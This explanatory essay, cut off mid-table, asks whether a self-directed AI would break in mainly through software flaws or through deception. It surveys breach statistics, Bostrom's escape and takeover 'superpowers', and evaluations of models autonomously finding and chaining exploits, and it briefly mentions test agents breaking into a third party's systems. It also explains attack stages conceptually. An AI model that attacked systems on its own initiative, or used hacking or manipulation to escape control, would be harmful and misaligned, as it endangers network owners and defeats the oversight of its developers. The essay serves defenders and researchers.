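# Would a sentient AI have an edge in hacking, or rely mainly on social engineering?

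## What the question asks and how break-ins happen

In everyday use, hacking means getting into computer systems without permission. Some attackers break the software's defenses. Others use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone who already has access. Writers on AI risk have asked which method an AI would use if it broke into systems for its own purposes, and whether it would do this better than people. The answer matters to anyone who defends a network, because repairing software does little to stop a caller who talks the help desk into resetting a password.

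People usually use "sentient AI" here to mean a self-directed AI, one that chooses its own targets and methods with no human operator, though strictly the term means an AI that has experiences. The closest existing systems are AI agents, language models that act over many steps with tools and a goal that someone has given them.

Three claims come up repeatedly. The first is that a sentient AI would be better than humans at technical hacking, because it reads code faster than any person and does not get bored. The second is that it would mainly manipulate people, because that is an easier way to break in, as human attackers learned long ago. Sceptics make the third claim, that the AI would have no real edge over people with computers, because hacking has been partly automated for decades and a person can run any tool that an AI can run.

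These claims can be true together. An AI could be excellent at technical hacking and still phone the help desk if the call takes ten minutes and the software route takes a week. Evidence of technical skill therefore doesn't refute the claim that it would mainly work on people. Refuting that claim requires knowing how much time and effort each route takes the AI, which may differ from what it takes a person. The claim that the AI has no real edge depends on which attacker it is compared with. A computer-assisted attacker, meaning a human with software tools, may have only an old network scanner or may have the same AI model. The AI could easily outdo the first and have little advantage over the second.

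### Bostrom's list

In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI that far exceeds human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated hacking and social manipulation as separate abilities. Chapter 6 lists them among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide written for an online reading group, describes the uses of each. The AI could use intelligence amplification to improve itself and strategizing to achieve distant goals despite opposition. Social manipulation could help it escape human control, win support and steer what people do. Hacking could also help it escape, and could let it steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research could produce weapons, surveillance and space transport, and economic productivity could pay for the rest.

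Bostrom listed hacking and social manipulation as separate skills, either of which an AI could use to escape. He did not predict which one an AI would rely on. He thought AI systems might differ widely in their skills, and that an AI strong in one narrow area, such as AI research, might build itself the skills it lacked.

Bostrom also reserves "super" for abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A hacker needs far less, since he only has to beat one organisation's defences once. An AI could therefore have a large edge in hacking and still fall far short of a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

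In a review of the book quoted in the same guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He pointed out that much bigger increases in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. The objection is fair when applied to break-ins. General intelligence may or may not make an attacker better at breaking into systems, and only the record of actual attacks and tests can show how much it helps.

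### Why sentience does no work

Two AIs with the same skills, tools and goals would send the same traffic and write the same messages even if only one of them had experiences, and the owner of the target network could not tell which one had broken in. The outcome would depend on skill, autonomy (how long the AI can carry on without a person's direction) and resources such as computing power, money and accounts. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). His scenarios of AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses require neither evil intent nor a human-like android, and the qualities he singles out, besides decision-making, are autonomy, automation and physical agency. Deceiving people doesn't require feelings either, because victims respond to what the deceiver says and does. Schneier recalls ELIZA, a crude conversational program of the 1960s.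 People confided deeply personal secrets to it although they knew it was a program, and the secretary of its maker, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The word "sentient" does suggest an AI with aims of its own, but "self-directed" covers that without any claim about an inner life.

### One break-in, step by step

Attackers usually work in stages. In reconnaissance, they learn what the target runs, who works there and which machines face the internet. Initial access is their first entry into the target's systems. The first machine rarely holds what they want, so they explore the network, try to gain administrator privileges and move to other machines on it, which is called lateral movement. They then steal what they want and often also deploy ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays.

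*M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes a case that is ordinary in most respects. The group that got in first, which Mandiant tracks as UNC6016, used malicious advertisements and manipulated search results to draw people who wanted popular software to websites it could control. This was a kind of reconnaissance that did not single out a victim. One user at the victim organisation looked for a well-known program for operating remote machines, then downloaded and ran a copy containing a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to return. This gave UNC6016 initial access. It then handed the backdoor to a second group, UNC4696, which makes its money from ransomware. UNC4696 moved laterally, planted more backdoors, stole a large volume of customer data, encrypted systems across the network and demanded payment.

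While Mandiant was still helping the organisation recover, someone there ran another doctored program. UNC6016 passed the new access to a different partner, which moved to other systems on the network and created accounts. This time the security team was on alert and removed the intruders within two hours, as they were trying to collect credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove identity to a system).

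In this case the break-in began with deception and continued with technical work. The 2017 break-in at the credit-reporting company Equifax began with a software flaw. As Schneier tells it, Chinese military hackers used a vulnerability in a software package called Apache Struts to get into a web portal for consumer complaints. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into access. Modern applications have hundreds or thousands of bugs, but most are harmless, and only those that an attacker can trigger for gain count as vulnerabilities. From the portal the hackers moved to other parts of the network, where they found usernames and passwords, and much of their further progress came from logging in with these. Over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people.

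Break-ins commonly combine deception with technical methods. In a 2025 campaign tracked by Mandiant, callers persuaded employees to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application. The attackers then used automated bulk requests to copy the company's records.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the newest of the telecommunications company's annual Data Breach Investigations Reports, found that attackers abused credentials as the first step in 13% of breaches but at some point in 39%. Looking only at the first step can therefore mislead. People contributed unintentionally to 62% of breaches, a figure that includes mistakes as well as deception. These figures don't measure exactly how many intrusions combine technical and social steps, but together with the cases they make it likely that most do. There is therefore little reason to think of hackers and social engineers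 as two separate groups.

Mandiant found criminal groups dividing the work, as in the UNC6016 hand-off, in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group's software now installs the second group's software automatically. Any claim about an AI's speed has to take into account how much human criminals have already automated.

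Attackers can also buy access. Verizon examined offers from initial access brokers, criminals who break into systems and sell the access, and found that an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator account about $1,300. An AI with money could therefore get in without hacking or deceiving anyone itself, which is one reason to list resources alongside skill.

### How human attackers get in

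Verizon analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, meaning messages that trick the recipient into giving up a password, money or access, accounted for 16%, and credential abuse for 13%. Another 6% began with pretexting, Verizon's term for live deception, in which the attacker uses an invented story in a back-and-forth conversation with the victim. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), stolen credentials were no longer the most common way in, for the first time in the series' 19 years. Part of their drop, from 22% to 13%, comes from a change in counting. Verizon had only just begun to track pretexting as a way in, and it would previously have counted some of those cases as credential abuse. Without the new category,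 credential abuse would have accounted for 16% of breaches.

Mandiant found that exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of the 2025 cases in which its investigators could identify how the attacker got in. Voice phishing, done by telephone, came next at 11%, followed by footholds left by another group (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and compromised or malicious websites (8%). Email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. Insiders, people with legitimate access who help an attacker, also accounted for 6%. Most were North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired, though Mandiant also found some bribery.

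Much of this technical hacking doesn't require great ingenuity. The United States government's cybersecurity agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, and Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws present in their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median repair took 43 days. Among the flaws that attackers exploited almost daily, four in five had entered the public register before 2024, so organisations had had about two years to fix them. Some attacks demand more skill, however. The three vulnerabilities that Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 were zero-days, flaws that attackers used before the software's maker knew of them. At least four groups probably exploited one of these, in the business software SAP NetWeaver, before SAP issued a repair in April 2025, and six more exploited it afterwards.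 AI systems that find many new flaws would add to a backlog that defenders are already failing to clear.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), which covers customers who rent computing from Google, shows the biggest shift. Third-party software that customers had installed was the way in for 2.9% of cases in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second. Over the same period, weak or absent credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%, and misconfiguration from 29.4% to 21%. Attackers mostly used publicly known flaws, and they acted quickly. Some were running cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines within about 48 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in a popular web framework.

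Google cautions that these percentages reflect only a subset of the activity it observed. The first-half figures are also exactly what one, ten and sixteen cases out of 34 would produce, so the 2.9% may well represent a single break-in. The direction of the change is believable, but the size of the jump is less reliable.

Google thinks it may have pushed attackers towards software flaws by making safer settings the default and protecting credentials better, which closed the easy routes. If that is right, whether people or software are the easier way in depends on the defences in place.

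### Why the counts disagree

The same Google publication also gives figures from cases that Mandiant handled across all the major cloud providers in the same six months. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in 2% of those cases, while problems with identity (logins, tokens, permissions and the people who hold them) were behind 83%. Read alone, the first set of figures would suggest that cloud break-ins are a software problem, and the second set would suggest the opposite.

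| Cases | Exploited software flaws | Stolen, weak or missing credentials | Phishing and live deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant, all investigations, 2025 | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases only, 2025 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| Google Cloud, its own customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | – |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cases across cloud providers, second half of 2025 | 2% | 21% | 29% |

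The reports cover different victims. The Google customers in the 44.5% figure run their own programs on rented machines, and anyone can find the unpatched ones by scanning the internet. Many of Mandiant's cloud cases involve business applications that a vendor runs and maintains. The vendor's customers have little software to leave unpatched, so the login is presumably their weakest point. Mandiant also sees only victims who hire professional investigators, and someone whose machine is secretly mining cryptocurrency may never do that. Verizon pools data from a changing group of contributors and has recently gathered more of it in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single flaw that one gang used against hundreds of companies can therefore weigh heavily in its data.

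How breaches begin also varies by industry. According to the executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare began with exploited flaws. In finance, 22% began with exploited flaws and 20% with phishing. An AI that picked its own targets would face those targets' defences, so the average over all victims would be of little use to it.

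The counts also depend on how each report defines its categories. Mandiant counts an entry as an exploit only if the flaw has a number in the public register. A tenth of its cases began from another group's foothold, which that group may have gained through a flaw, a fake download or a phone call, but these are all counted together. Verizon leaves breaches that stem from error or misuse of legitimate access out of its count of first steps, so malicious insiders, 6% of Mandiant's cases, hardly appear there. In another 2025 campaign, attackers stole access tokens from the maker of a sales application and used them to copy its customers' data. Google Cloud files this under compromised third parties, though credential theft would have been just as reasonable.

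All of these counts describe human attackers, some of whom had help from AI. The median attacker in one part of Verizon's data had researched or used AI assistance for 15 documented techniques, most of them already well known. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The figures are therefore a baseline for people with ordinary tools and modest help from AI, and they predate the stronger models of 2026.

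Break-ins that use stolen credentials are the hardest to classify as attacks on people or on machines. Often nobody was tricked into giving the credentials up. Mandiant's definition of stolen credentials includes passwords that malware collected from an infected computer, logins left exposed in a database or in published source code, and old leaks for sale on criminal forums. Google Cloud describes an intruder who got in late in 2025 with access keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 security incident at a password-management company. Other credentials are stolen through a trick, such as when a user installs a fake program and malware then takes their passwords. By the time the attacker logs in, investigators may have no way to tell whether a trick was involved.

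Which route ranks first depends on how much of the credential abuse began with deception. In Verizon's figures, 31% of breaches begin with software flaws and 22% with phishing or pretexting. Software flaws stay ahead if deception lay behind none of the credential abuse, but deception leads by 35% to 31% if it lay behind all of it. The human record therefore only weakly supports the idea that an AI would mainly work on people because they are the easier way in. Attackers who were free to choose have used software flaws about as often as deception, and a count of successful entries leaves out the failed attempts that would show which route was easier.

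## Finding and exploiting software flaws

Attackers exploited software flaws to get into roughly a third of the victims that Verizon and Mandiant counted, and many of those flaws had been public for years. An attacker has to find a flaw that nobody has fixed, or use a published one before the target installs the fix. Either takes skill that few people have. During 2026 language models became much better at this work, though the evidence is clearer for some steps than for others.

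### From a suspicion to a working exploit

An attacker usually starts by studying the program. If they have its source code, the text its developers wrote, they look for places where the program handles outside data, such as a file it opens or a web page it displays. Without the source code, they have to reverse engineer the program, which means working out what it does from the compiled version that users run or from how it responds to odd input.

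Suppose part of a program sets aside memory for a 100-character name but never checks the name's length. A longer name would spill into the neighbouring memory and overwrite whatever the program keeps there. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. An attacker who reads this code only suspects a flaw, because another part of the program may already reject long names. To confirm it, the attacker writes a proof of concept, an input meant to trigger the flaw, and runs the program on it. If the flaw is real, the program often crashes.

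A crash gives the attacker no access. Building an exploit means controlling exactly what is written to memory and where, so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. This is called arbitrary code execution, and modern systems try to prevent it. For example, they randomize the layout of memory, so the attacker may first need a way to read memory to learn the layout, and then a way to write to the right spot.

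Even an attacker who can run code on a machine may not fully control it. Browsers run the code in web pages inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with few rights, so an attacker who takes over that area needs a second flaw to get out and perhaps a third to gain administrator rights on the machine. Linking flaws this way, called chaining, can make a bug that looked harmless by itself dangerous.

An attacker who uses a published flaw can skip the first steps, since the description and the patch show where the flaw is. The attacker still has to write the exploit and, if necessary, chain it with others.

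### What older tools left to people

People automated parts of the search for software flaws long before language models existed. A fuzzer feeds a program random input, often millions of times, and records what makes it crash. A static analyser scans code for patterns that often go wrong. Debuggers and disassemblers show what a compiled program is doing. An AI agent can run all of these too, so the tools themselves give neither people nor AI an edge.

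People still had to decide where to look, which crashes mattered and how to turn one into an exploit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's models, researchers usually point an AI agent at a promising part of the program, contribute knowledge and ideas, and keep the agent out of dead ends. The strongest tests of 2026 measured what the model could do without this help.

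Fuzzers also miss flaws that cause no crash. In a logic flaw, the program does what its developer wrote, but the developer made a mistake about whom or what to trust. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes such a case. Criminals were planning to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for administering computers. They had a zero-day that let them skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the purpose of the check. According to Google, the strongest language models are good at spotting such contradictions because they can work out what the developer intended, although they still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large companies.

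Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It bases this on the exploit's code, which had the textbook layout and tutorial-style explanations typical of language models, along with a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

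The exploit also required a valid username and password, so the criminals would first have had to steal them, buy them or trick people into revealing them. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

### Mythos Preview: exploiting and finding

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, and had chained several flaws together, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

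Sceptics suspected that Mythos' abilities were exaggerated, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached a different conclusion on each.

To measure how well models exploit software flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and plotted the scores of successive models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had some reason to doubt the gap between the two models, because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests so easy for both models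 that they could hardly show a difference.

The two models differed on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model can demonstrate up to 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash and reading and writing memory, to arbitrary code execution. Developments Today's *Benchmarking a more dangerous capability frontier* gives Mythos Preview an average of 9.90 out of 16 with occasional nudges from a person and 9.55 without them. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 on two. This difference matters more than the gap in average scores because an attacker has little use for an unfinished exploit.

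The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations with access to the model was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and organisations that suddenly search much harder will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is presumably easier when someone has already picked out the relevant code, so this doesn't prove that a small model would have found the flaws in a whole operating system.

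The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, contrast with the spike. Several AI tools had reportedly searched its code before Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AIs were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case even a much better tool would have found little.

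Companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that the leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. In Epoch AI's review, these are the most direct comparisons with people, but they are the companies' own judgments, and nobody gave human experts the same task under the same conditions.

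Skill in exploiting flaws can also reduce the work of finding them. A model that suspects a flaw can try to build an exploit for it, and if the exploit works, the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview's reports contained fewer false alarms, which otherwise take up a lot of human experts' time. An attacker would benefit in the same way. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

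### What GPT-6 Astra could do alone

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI ran most of the tests behind this rating, and the security lab Irregular ran others. The tests mainly compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

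| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, with partial credit | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various programs, without partial credit | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse engineer 262 compiled files, with four tries at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 pieces of software, all but one through a zero-day | 4.5% | 45.5% |
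| FrontierCyber | Attack real products in 226 challenges with no planted flaw | 15% | 38% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative of these results because, as OpenAI warns, Astra may have seen the flaws during training. In one task, Astra was given a description of a 2023 flaw and its fix, but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, published in 2024, and used that to get code execution. This would work for a real attacker if the target also had the second flaw, but it is poor evidence that Astra could exploit a flaw it had never seen.

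OpenAI therefore built a second version from newer flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this version contains 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, and the system card adds that all of them became public after the period Astra's training data covers. Astra achieved full code execution on these far more often than Sol, while producing far less text. This result isn't directly comparable to the perfect score on the public test, because that test takes the best of five attempts and rewards partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer result by the rate of full code execution. During the newer test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and used them in its exploits.

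Astra scored much lower on ExploitGym, at 42.4%, but this understates what it can do because not every flaw in the test can lead to code execution. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the original 898 flaws could, with standard protections switched off. If the same share holds for the 869 that OpenAI used, Astra exploited 61–71% of the exploitable flaws. OpenAI ran this test offline, which matters because agents working on ExploitGym had earlier broken into a third party's systems in the Hugging Face incident.

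Most software an attacker encounters comes without source code, so the reverse-engineering result also matters. The test uses 19 privately developed programs to keep it out of training data. Astra solved nearly all of it while producing about a quarter as much text as Sol.

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on two widely used and heavily protected targets, a browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the system). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are AI agents working under its direction. After 29 hours it had found several new flaws in the browser and chained them into an attack that escaped the sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra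 to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours.

These are the strongest results in the published evidence, and they cover every step from reading code to chaining. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because Astra worked on copies in a laboratory, where it could crash the target repeatedly without alerting anyone. An attacker can do the same with any product it can obtain and run, but not with software that exists only on the victim's servers.

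### Real products in FrontierCyber

FrontierCyber comes closer to what an attacker faces. Irregular gives the model current, publicly available software and hardware and a verifiable goal, such as changing a particular message on a phone. Nobody has planted a flaw, and there may not be an easy one to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol.

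Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven elite challenges, but seven is too few to show much more than that such challenges aren't easy for these models. The labels are apparently a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a language model, since Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones and Astra did better on hard than on medium. A model that fails most medium challenges may therefore still succeed against a target that a human expert would consider hard.

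In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that let it run commands on the server. The exploit required only network access to the server. In another challenge, Astra got code execution in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw.

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra succeed against a hardened kernel and the public version of a browser. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the targets and set-ups differed. For example, Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of subagents. The time and computing power a model gets could matter a great deal. If so, a self-directed AI's ability to hack well-defended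 targets would depend partly on its money and hardware.

Solving these challenges is also getting cheaper. Irregular estimates that each solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token (the unit of text by which AI companies charge). An attacker that can try many targets cheaply doesn't need a high success rate on each.

### Did AI cause the rise in attacks?

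*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of about eight a month in 2025.

Chance alone would rarely produce a rise from eight to 22. But this is a single month, and zero-days tend to come in groups because one exploit chain may use several. Defenders can also discover an attack long after it began, so better detection would raise the count even if attackers had changed nothing.

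Greig's *Google* (2026), a news story about the company's September analysis, reports that the number of newly published vulnerabilities also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. These totals include flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was available, and Google attributes the increase mainly to those, "rather than a flood of new zero-days." The August count of 22 suggests that zero-days may have started to rise too, but it would take several such months to establish a trend.

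AI very likely explains much of the growth in published flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, and what kinds they discover. Kovacs adds in the news story *Google* (2026) that the flaws AI discovers are more likely to allow remote code execution (running commands on someone else's machine over a network). This may partly reflect what people use AI to look for, since nobody spends much on searching for trivial bugs.

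Most published flaws, however, are never used in an attack. The 141 exploited ones amount to roughly one in 500 of the flaws published in 2026, so doubling discoveries need not double the number of break-ins. Attributing attacks to AI requires evidence that attackers used it. Google saw APT45, a hacking group associated with North Korea, send a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks the group could hardly have managed so many exploits without AI. The evidence for zero-days is the criminal case from May, in which the code shows signs of having been written by a model.

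Other zero-day attacks fit an older pattern. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, summarised an August 2026 campaign in which the North Korean group Lazarus attacked defence companies through a Windows zero-day, using fake job offers to get victims to open malicious files. As a state-backed group, Lazarus could have found or bought the zero-day without AI.

AI has therefore probably made attackers quicker to exploit published flaws. It may also have contributed to the rise in zero-days, but the only evidence for that is one well-documented case and the timing of the rise. Google is cautious even about published flaws, writing only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI more efficient for these than for discovering new ones.

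### The race between patch and exploit

Attackers can use a patch, the update that repairs a flaw, to find the flaw itself. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines the developer changed, and work backwards to the mistake. Users are then at risk unless they install the patch before attackers build an exploit.

This used to give defenders some time, because few attackers could build a difficult exploit quickly. That time can now be only days. In an episode from February 2026, an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within seven. The AI was working for the defenders, but its discovery still led to attacks once it became public. Verizon's median repair time of 43 days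 is far too slow to prevent attacks that start this soon.

ExploitBench gives the model the flawed program, the repaired one and the changes between them, much as any attacker has when an open-source project publishes a fix. High scores may therefore be more relevant to the race to exploit patches than to zero-days. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that by November a framework was turning patches into exploits with no human involved.

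Published flaws are attractive to an attacker because someone else has already found them and many targets will remain unpatched for weeks. A self-directed AI would need zero-days mainly against organisations that patch quickly, or if it wanted to attack before anyone else knew the flaw existed.

### Can defenders get there first?

Project Glasswing is based on the idea that defenders can use the same models before attackers do. Defenders have some natural advantages because they have their own source code, can tell the model how the system is supposed to work, and can have many teams search at once. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against those users.

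Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in the two versions of Chrome it released in June 2026, with help from its own AI tools, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google* (2026). The previous 23 versions, released over two years, fixed 1,036 in total. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise it, starting with American utilities, local governments, community banks and other organisations with few security staff.

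Having defenders find and patch flaws faster works best for software like Chrome, which updates itself on most people's machines. Many of the flaws published in 2026 were in the products of a handful of companies, including the router maker Totolink, and the owner of a home router may never install an update. Verizon's figures on unrepaired flaws suggest that businesses aren't much better at installing them. Until these users install a patch, it mainly gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, so faster discovery by defenders could leave these users worse off for a while.

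The defenders' head start is also temporary. GPT-5.5 was available while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and Astra followed within five months. AI companies try to prolong the head start by limiting what the public versions will do. At launch, Astra would review code and write patches for ordinary users but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol.

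Refusals of this kind are meant for people who ask a model for help, and a self-directed AI would not have to ask. OpenAI treats a model that attacks systems on its own initiative as a separate danger. To guard against it, OpenAI trains the model to stay within its task and runs monitors that can stop the model.

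## Moving through a network, compared with professional testers

An attacker can take days to get from the first compromised machine to the valuable data and administrator accounts, and until recently AI agents were bad at tasks that long. The best evidence on how they now compare with people comes from a 2025 contest on a university network and from the British government's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring attacks.

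### After the first machine

The attacker starts by finding out which other machines respond, what software they run and which accounts exist. Many companies keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's central register of users, machines and permissions. Servers called domain controllers check logins against this register, so an attacker who takes them over controls nearly everything else on the network.

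To get that far, the attacker collects credentials. People leave passwords in scripts and shared folders, and a machine may still hold the login secrets of an administrator who used it that morning. Each new credential opens a few more machines, and one of these may hold a more powerful credential. If the attacker runs out of new credentials, they have to exploit another flaw or try a different route.

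CISA (2024), the United States government's cybersecurity agency, describes how its own testers got stuck in this way. They were a red team, who play the attacker with permission, and were testing a federal organisation. They took over one part of the network completely but had no credentials for the Windows part. They got into that part by phishing the organisation's staff, which they had been doing at the same time. There they found unsecured administrator credentials, took over the whole domain and then broke into a partner organisation. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase of the test.

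This team used phishing to get past an obstacle that had stopped its technical attack. An attacker who could only target software would have needed another way past it.

### Why long attacks were hard for AI agents

Small failure rates add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete about 72%. Real attackers can usually try something else after a failure, so an agent's success depends heavily on noticing that a step has failed and remembering what it hasn't tried yet.

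A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and hours of scan results and error messages exceed that limit. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the university contest. Their paper, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, reports that most existing agents lost sight of the overall task and reported little more than a scanner would show. One agent, Incalmo, followed a rigid plan, got stuck in early reconnaissance and found nothing. OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped after 17 minutes, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025).

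Models have since become much better at long tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. By May 2026, with the same limit on how much text it could process, Mythos Preview had solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI thinks each would take an expert at least eight hours.

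The comparison is rough because AISI timed people on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few human timings for the longest tasks. Each task also tests a narrow skill, such as reverse engineering, in a self-contained set-up, so a model could do well on all of them and still be unable to find its way through a network.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

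Lin and colleagues tested agents on a real network, at Stanford University's computer science department. It had about 8,000 machines, most running Unix-type systems and only a few running Windows. Ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents looked for flaws and exploited them where they could. Each had an ordinary student's account and a virtual machine with standard attack tools, so they started with a small foothold. The rules forbade destructive actions and social engineering.

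The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, which organises the work of existing language models. A supervisor keeps a task list and notes, and gives sub-agents jobs with instructions written for each one. Another module tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. To keep going for many hours, ARTEMIS works in sessions. After each session, it summarises its progress, clears the model's working memory and continues from the summary.

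One version ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5. The other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors, and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, about as long as the professionals worked.

| Place | Entrant | Valid flaws | Share of reports that were valid | Severity score | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
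| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 |
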